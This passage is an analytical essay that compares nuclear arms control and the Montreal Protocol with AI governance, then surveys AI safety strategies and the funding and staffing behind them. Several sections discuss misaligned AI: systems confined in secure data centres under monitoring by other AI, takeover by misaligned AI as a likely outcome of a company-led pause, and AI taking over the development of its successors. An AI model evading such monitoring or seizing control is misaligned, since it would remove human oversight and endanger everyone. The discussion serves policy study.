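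### Did the protocol create its own technology?

Many writers say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes were ready. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tests this by measuring research on substitutes before and after the agreement. She compares molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone, which separates the protocol's effect from general growth in chemical research.

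For example, suppose inventors file 20 patents a year on each group before 1987. Afterwards they file 60 a year on the substitutes and 30 on the comparison molecules. General growth explains 10 of the 40 extra patents, which leaves 30 that something specific to ozone must explain. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the method.)

Dugoua finds that patents on CFC substitutes increased after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, relative to the comparison molecules. In the version published in 2025, she concludes that the protocol increased both science and innovation on alternatives. She contrasts this with the common beliefs that substitutes were readily available and that countries reach agreements only when costs are already low.

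Her result is compatible with what DuPont knew in 1980. A company can know that a molecule might work long before it has a safe product, a factory and customers, and the protocol gave companies a reason to do the remaining work. The known candidates may also have helped governments agree, since negotiators could expect a binding limit to bring substitutes to market within a few years.

The method cannot easily separate the protocol's effect from the effects of other ozone-related developments at about the same time. News of the Antarctic hole and the prospect of new American rules would also have encouraged work on substitutes but not on the comparison molecules. The evidence that political pressure on CFCs led to new technology is therefore stronger than the evidence that the treaty alone did.

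The London School of Economics' summary of *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* describes the Montreal Protocol as "low-ambition but binding" and suggests that such agreements can improve the balance of costs and benefits over time. In Barrett's example of ten countries switching technology, research lowered the cost until a treaty could be self-enforcing. In the ozone case, a modest treaty came first and prompted the research, and cheaper technology then made a stricter treaty acceptable.

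### Counting missiles from space

Reconnaissance did not always help diplomacy. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and a summit in Paris collapsed. That August, an American satellite in the secret CORONA programme returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union. Satellites crossed the same territory as the U-2, but much higher and without a pilot. Soviet satellites eventually did the same over America.

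In Moscow on 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on missile defence and an Interim Agreement that capped their launchers for long-range missiles. Researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify limits without entering the other side's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Both agreements relied on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. In a 1972 speech quoted by The Space Review, CIA director Richard Helms called photographic satellites the primary means of verification.

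The SALT I negotiators wrote limits that satellite cameras could check. They counted launchers instead of missiles, because a country can keep spare missiles in a warehouse but cannot easily hide a silo that takes months to dig. The two sides also agreed not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles or significantly enlarge existing ones (Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*).

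Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The SALT I Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and its text, reproduced by the National Academies, let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. The United States was then fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022). By 1975, it had replaced single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones in 550 silos, adding 1,100 warheads without building any new silos.

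The limits of satellites only partly explain this gap. The United States led in multiple warheads and did not want to give up the advantage, so better cameras might not have produced a limit. Later negotiators found ways to count warheads that satellites could not see. They agreed to treat every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads it had been tested with, and from the late 1980s both countries accepted inspectors. Inspections became possible mainly because Gorbachev was willing to open Soviet bases, which the Soviet leadership had not been willing to do in 1963.

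### Which came first?

The order of events differed from one agreement to the next.

| Agreement | When the technology was ready | When governments were willing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | By 1958 for most tests above ground | After the missile crisis of October 1962 |
| Missile limits, 1972 | From 1960, when satellites first returned photographs | From 1969, when talks began |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Candidates by about 1980, most products after 1987 | From about 1986 |
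| Complete test ban, 1996 | Stewardship in the 1990s, most of the monitoring network after 1996 | Enough to sign in 1996, not yet enough to bring it into force |

The technology for the 1963 and 1972 agreements existed before governments were ready to sign them. Research on CFC substitutes was delayed until there was a political signal. Both technology and politics have delayed a complete test ban. Governments that wanted one in 1958 lacked reliable ways to monitor underground tests. They now have much better ones, but several of these governments no longer want to ratify a ban.

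Technology and political will were complements in all four agreements, but one did not reliably produce the other. The limited test ban also suggests a way to act on partial progress, since the two governments banned the tests they could already monitor and kept arguing about the rest instead of waiting for seismologists to finish their work.

### How AI differs

AI leaves less time than nuclear arms control did for monitoring technology to improve and for governments to reach agreement. Twelve years passed between the first satellite photographs and the 1972 agreements, and 38 between the Geneva conference and the complete test ban. A one-kiloton explosion released the same energy throughout those years, so better instruments steadily made violations easier to find. But the computing needed for a dangerous AI system keeps shrinking as algorithms improve, so monitoring would have to improve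 quickly to remain as effective.

AI development is much less visible from outside than nuclear tests or missile silos. Explosions in the atmosphere spread debris across borders, and satellites can photograph silos. A large data centre is also visible and draws a great deal of power, but a photograph doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The work inside can change while the building stays the same, as the warheads inside a missile can. A limit on buildings or chips alone could push competition into better algorithms, just as the 1972 limits left the superpowers free to compete in warheads. States would probably need sensors or inspectors inside data centres much earlier than they needed inspectors at missile bases.

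Small violations may also matter more for AI than for nuclear testing. According to Liang, the National Research Council's panel judged that undetected nuclear tests below 100 tons could help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield bombs. A country that already has a large arsenal gains little from such tests, so a ban can work despite some uncertainty about them. But a single hidden AI training run could give a state a model far ahead of its rival's, and the state could use that model to speed up further research.

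The ozone agreement is a more hopeful comparison for AI, depending on what governments restrict. DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell a substitute to the same customers. A binding AI safety standard could work similarly because developers that found cheaper ways to meet it would gain an advantage, which would give them a reason to fund alignment research. A cap on capability would leave developers with no replacement product to sell, so they would have more reason to resist it.

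## How do the main strategies divide effort between the two?

Past agreements on weapons and pollution needed both technology and political will, but people planning for advanced AI disagree about which to pursue first. Some want governments to halt development until researchers solve alignment. Others want a negotiated slowdown built around alignment research, or a slowdown among democracies that preserves their lead over China. Still others want technical work without any deal.

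### Agreement before alignment

Under MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.), a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence while leaving today's AI in use. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move any group of more than 16 high-end chips into a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban large training runs and some kinds of research. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt its project.

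The halt has to cover the whole world because a narrower one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In the earlier model of research and time, researchers with a success rate of 0.2 per year have a 10% chance of solving alignment within six months, 33% within two years and 98% within twenty.

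The October 2025 superintelligence statement takes the same position more briefly, but does not say how governments would enforce a prohibition. The treaty draft suggests requiring strong controls on misuse and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor, in addition to progress in alignment, before the halt ends.

On this view, a halt is partly a substitute for alignment, because it prevents disaster even while alignment research is failing. The worse that research goes, the more valuable the halt becomes. But a halt is also a complement, because it gives researchers more time, and their success would allow the halt to end.

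The most obvious objection is that neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that this was true in mid-2025, but think leaders would act if they understood the danger, because in other fields no government knowingly accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits as support grows. Critics also fear that the monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people could control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the monitoring would.

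### A slowdown built around alignment research

The authors of Plan A sympathise with a full halt but doubt that it would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons for not going too slowly:

- Treaties break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Some chips would stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
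- Training keeps getting cheaper. Eventually a few scattered supercomputers would be enough to build a dangerous system, and no inspector could find them all.

Plan A would use an agreement between the United States and China to solve alignment within a decade or so. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that both could audit. Companies in several countries would keep training models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments would jointly raise. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and put AI systems of that level to work on alignment.

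In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI systems might be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on keeping them inside secure data centres, where AI from other companies and countries would monitor them. Researchers would then try to make them honest enough to trust with alignment research.

In this plan, the two efforts are clearly complements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. He thought a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might finish in a few years. Suppose human researchers succeed at a rate of 0.05 per year, and AI help raises that to 0.5 in the second half of a ten-year slowdown. Their chance of success is then 94%. Without AI help,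 it is 39% over ten years and 10% over two.

In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion might be that nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like modern methods, and he expects people to push ahead anyway. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But it rejects a full halt because it expects agreements to collapse, and a long extension of the pause would face the same danger. Soares still thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

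A collapse would be especially dangerous because the world would have far more chips by then. Plan A would therefore make new data centres easy for a rival to destroy. China would build its new ones in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, so that either country could destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its homeland. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this.

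Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and he sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that would probably not listen. He has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

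### Democracies first

Amodei also starts at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps, which may overlap:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
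3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic has begun the first step on its own. In November, Amodei outlined a law for the second step that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. In the third step, the United States would pursue cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

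Pacing and alignment are complements in this strategy, because the slowdown is meant to give safety work time to keep up. But the American lead is partly a substitute for an agreement with China, because a country that is a year ahead can slow down for most of a year without its rival's cooperation.

IFP argues for extending that lead, which it says would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research and more leverage over competitors. It recommends tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, better protection for model weights, and measures to stop rivals from copying American models by training on their outputs. It also proposes "if-then" pacing, in which the government would identify dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and computing power into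 safety research, defences against misuse, or new uses for existing AI. Limiting capability research would then directly increase the resources for alignment.

A lead provides less time than a global agreement could. With a success rate of 0.2 per year and the whole lead spent on alignment, extending the lead from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 10% to 18%.

Seeking a lead may also make a later agreement harder. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares a moratorium, cooperative development and the pursuit of strategic advantage. It finds that governments could switch fairly easily from cooperation to pursuing advantage, but that switching back would be much harder because acting alone and intensifying the race undermine cooperation. As Daley argued, a government that expects its lead to last also has less reason to accept monitoring. Amodei can point out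 that the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents while export controls remained in place, but this is weak evidence that seeking a lead leaves room for a later agreement, because the channel restricts neither side's development.

### Doing without a deal

Opponents of agreements argue that they are infeasible, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would sign or because both would cheat. They also argue that agreements would do harm by delaying medical and economic benefits, giving governments too much control over computing, or letting an authoritarian state win. Some critics listed by Mowshowitz think agreements are unnecessary, because superintelligence is far off or markets will take care of alignment.

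Amodei gives the most developed account of how market incentives might work, although he also wants legislation. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" should work best for measures that recruits and customers can see and that cost little to copy. It offers less protection against a rival that saves time by skipping an expensive safety measure they can't see. He also admits that a company does more to improve others' practices when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

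Other strategies rely on rapid technical progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the severe risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and develops a mainly technical approach. It does not argue against an international agreement, but it is a good example of what a company can plan without one.

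*We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises that approach for depending on a series of eight conditions, because the plan could fail if any one of them doesn't hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the plan has only a 43% chance of working. But some steps have built-in alternatives. For example, the plan could still work if an early system were misaligned, as long as researchers could easily spot the misalignment.

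An agreement would be another way to avert disaster. If it independently had a 30% chance of working, it would raise the overall chance of success from 43% to 60%. But if each of the eight conditions had a 98% chance of holding, the technical plan would have an 85% chance of working, and the agreement would add less than five percentage points. Someone confident in technical work can therefore reasonably think an agreement is hardly needed.

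Whether alignment can replace an international agreement also depends on how many resources it takes. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft research notes by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of Plan A. If a leading company finds an alignment method that takes few extra resources, it can share the method and expect competitors to use it. If the method takes many, competitors in a hurry will refuse it, and a leader that uses it may fall behind. The leader must then get governments to require everyone to use it, stay ahead of its competitors despite the extra work, or sabotage them.

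Even an alignment method that adds little overhead could cause trouble if people trusted it too soon. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* warns that such plans might give people an excuse to call for "full speed ahead", which would be disastrous if the plans then failed, but it still considers them worth pursuing.

### Matching the research to the political will

Greenblatt's "Plans A, B, C, and D" treats these strategies as responses to different amounts of political will. Researchers cannot choose how much of it there is, so they should prepare work that suits the world they expect. *AI 2040* uses the same letters and adds a Plan S for shutting everything down.

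| Plan | Who slows down | Time for safety work | Research that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a verified deal | About a decade | New designs that researchers can understand or prove safe |
| B | The United States, while obstructing China's projects | As long as it can delay China | Security, and work that extends the lead |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 1 to 12 months | Making AI trustworthy enough to take over safety research |
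| D | Nobody, by default | Very little | Basic safeguards that staff can add during the race |

The notes by Greenblatt and Larsen explain Plan C in the most detail. The leading company keeps training more capable models until they could, if aligned, do both AI research and safety research without people. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy. Finally, it has them develop safe successors, keeping a little of the lead so they don't have to rush.

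The company pauses late because stronger AI makes each month of safety work more productive. A six-month pause achieves as much as 18 months of ordinary work if AI triples the pace of research, and as much as five years if AI speeds it up tenfold. But waiting also raises the risk of losing control before the pause begins. A company with a longer lead could stop earlier, and one with poor security might do better to advance only as fast as China, since Chinese developers would be copying its discoveries anyway.

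The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and expects real companies to behave less carefully than the plan assumes. It therefore recommends using AI to improve verification technology and demonstrate the dangers, which could persuade governments to move to Plan A or B.

The best research to pursue depends on what agreement is expected, as an example with invented numbers shows. One team tries to design a provably safe kind of AI, which lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points in a ten-year slowdown but not at all in a race. Another team improves the monitoring of existing models, which lowers the risk by 1 point in a slowdown and 4 points in a race.

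| Chance of a ten-year slowdown | Average benefit of the new design | Average benefit of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 30% | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

The new design is the better use of effort only if the chance of a slowdown is above 31%, and Plan A estimates a lower chance. As an agreement becomes more likely, the design work becomes more valuable and the monitoring less valuable. Long-term alignment research such as the design work therefore complements an agreement, while emergency safeguards such as monitoring substitute for one.

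Work that makes an agreement more likely can compete with both. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60% in a race and 15% in a slowdown. Verification research that raised the chance of a slowdown by 5 percentage points would lower the overall risk by 2.25 points, which is more than the new design offers when a slowdown is unlikely.

### Who works on what?

The two fields seem closer in size than they used to be. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the latest count found, estimates that there were about 600 full-time equivalent workers in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Its author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Some of the increase comes from including more organisations, so actual growth was probably slower.

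Only some of the 500 work on agreements between states. The total also includes campaigners, forecasters and 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces EU law. The count, which lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, may also be too low. One commenter inferred from past revisions that the true total could be 50% to 100% higher. Such figures also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. Still, the numbers are small compared with the companies' capability staff. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

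Charitable money is growing much faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists totals that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, although the $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks.

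These figures do not cleanly separate technical work from governance. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building, but training programmes can produce policy staff as well as researchers. Other funders mix the two deliberately. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports speed limits and off-switches for AI as well as technical controls built into hardware.

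### MIRI changes course

MIRI made the clearest move from technical alignment to policy. After many years of work on alignment, it changed its priorities in 2023 to policy, communications and research, with research likely to come last. Bourgon (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had also made officials more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described growing pessimism about alignment and relatively more hope for agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

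MIRI kept doing some technical work. In a forum discussion started by Roko, a member of its communications team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, though much less than before, and had set up a Technical Governance Team. That team later wrote the draft treaty, which draws on knowledge of chips, training and algorithms as well as law.

One commenter on Bourgon's announcement thought the change would probably do net harm, because MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. The headcount doesn't point to a general exodus, since its fitted trend has technical staff growing by 21% a year. But that trend doesn't show how many more people would have joined if MIRI had not changed course.

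### Do the two compete for the same resources?

People are the scarcest shared resource. Some can move between technical and policy work, as MIRI's staff show, and the same engineers could build safety tests for a company or a treaty. But many skills don't transfer. A diplomat cannot easily take up interpretability, and another commenter on Bourgon's announcement wondered whether researchers hired for their technical knowledge could succeed at policy.

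The two efforts compete less for money than for workers. A charity can fund either one, but donations have more than tripled in a year while the number of workers has grown by perhaps a quarter, so a good project in one field is now less likely to lose its funding to the other. The money AI companies spend on alignment for commercial reasons would probably not go to diplomacy otherwise.

Political attention is harder to expand, but alignment research needs less of it than a treaty does. Seeking an agreement with China conflicts more directly with seeking a lead over it than with alignment research. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but China might want them relaxed in exchange for accepting limits on AI. An American president may therefore have to choose between a longer lead and a better chance of a deal, while alignment research can continue either way.

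### What divides the strategies

People who think alignment is nearly impossible with current methods tend to favour a long halt, and people who think it is easy see less need for one. A middle view, described in *Senses of alignment by default*, is that researchers can solve alignment with special effort. This view supports heavy spending on research, along with regulation and coordination. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that even if alignment is easy, a moratorium can still reduce misuse, instability and the risk of war when little time remains.

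The time remaining also determines which tools an agreement can use. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of the work by 2032. Astral Codex Ten estimates that monitoring equipment for Plan A will take one or two years to develop. If 2028 is right, governments would have to rely on inspectors and shutdowns at first, and alignment researchers would have to focus on methods that already nearly work.

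Plan A also depends on catching cheats. If governments found only 90% of existing chips instead of 98.5%, a secret project could have nearly seven times as much computing power, and the slowdown would probably have to end sooner. The 98.5% is the plan's own estimate, and no government has tried such a search. Someone who expects governments to find a much smaller share has a good reason to prefer a lead over rivals to a deal with them.

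The remaining disagreement is about how bad it would be for a rival to win. Suppose a government thinks that racing with a lead carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and a 10% risk that its rival wins without a catastrophe. A deal would lower the first risk to 20% but raise the second to 30%, because the rival might cheat. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of *r*, the expected loss is 0.30 + 0.10*r* from racing and 0.20 + 0.30*r* from the deal, so the government prefers the deal if *r* is below 0.5.

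| Change | The government prefers a deal if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Better monitoring cuts the risk that the rival wins under a deal to 20% | 1.00 |
| An alignment advance halves the risk of catastrophe with either choice | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 |

With better monitoring, the government prefers a deal unless it considers a rival's victory at least as bad as a catastrophe. The alignment advance makes both choices safer but makes the deal relatively less attractive, because a rival's victory becomes a larger share of what the government fears. In this example, a government that wanted the advance without weakening the case for a deal would also need better monitoring.
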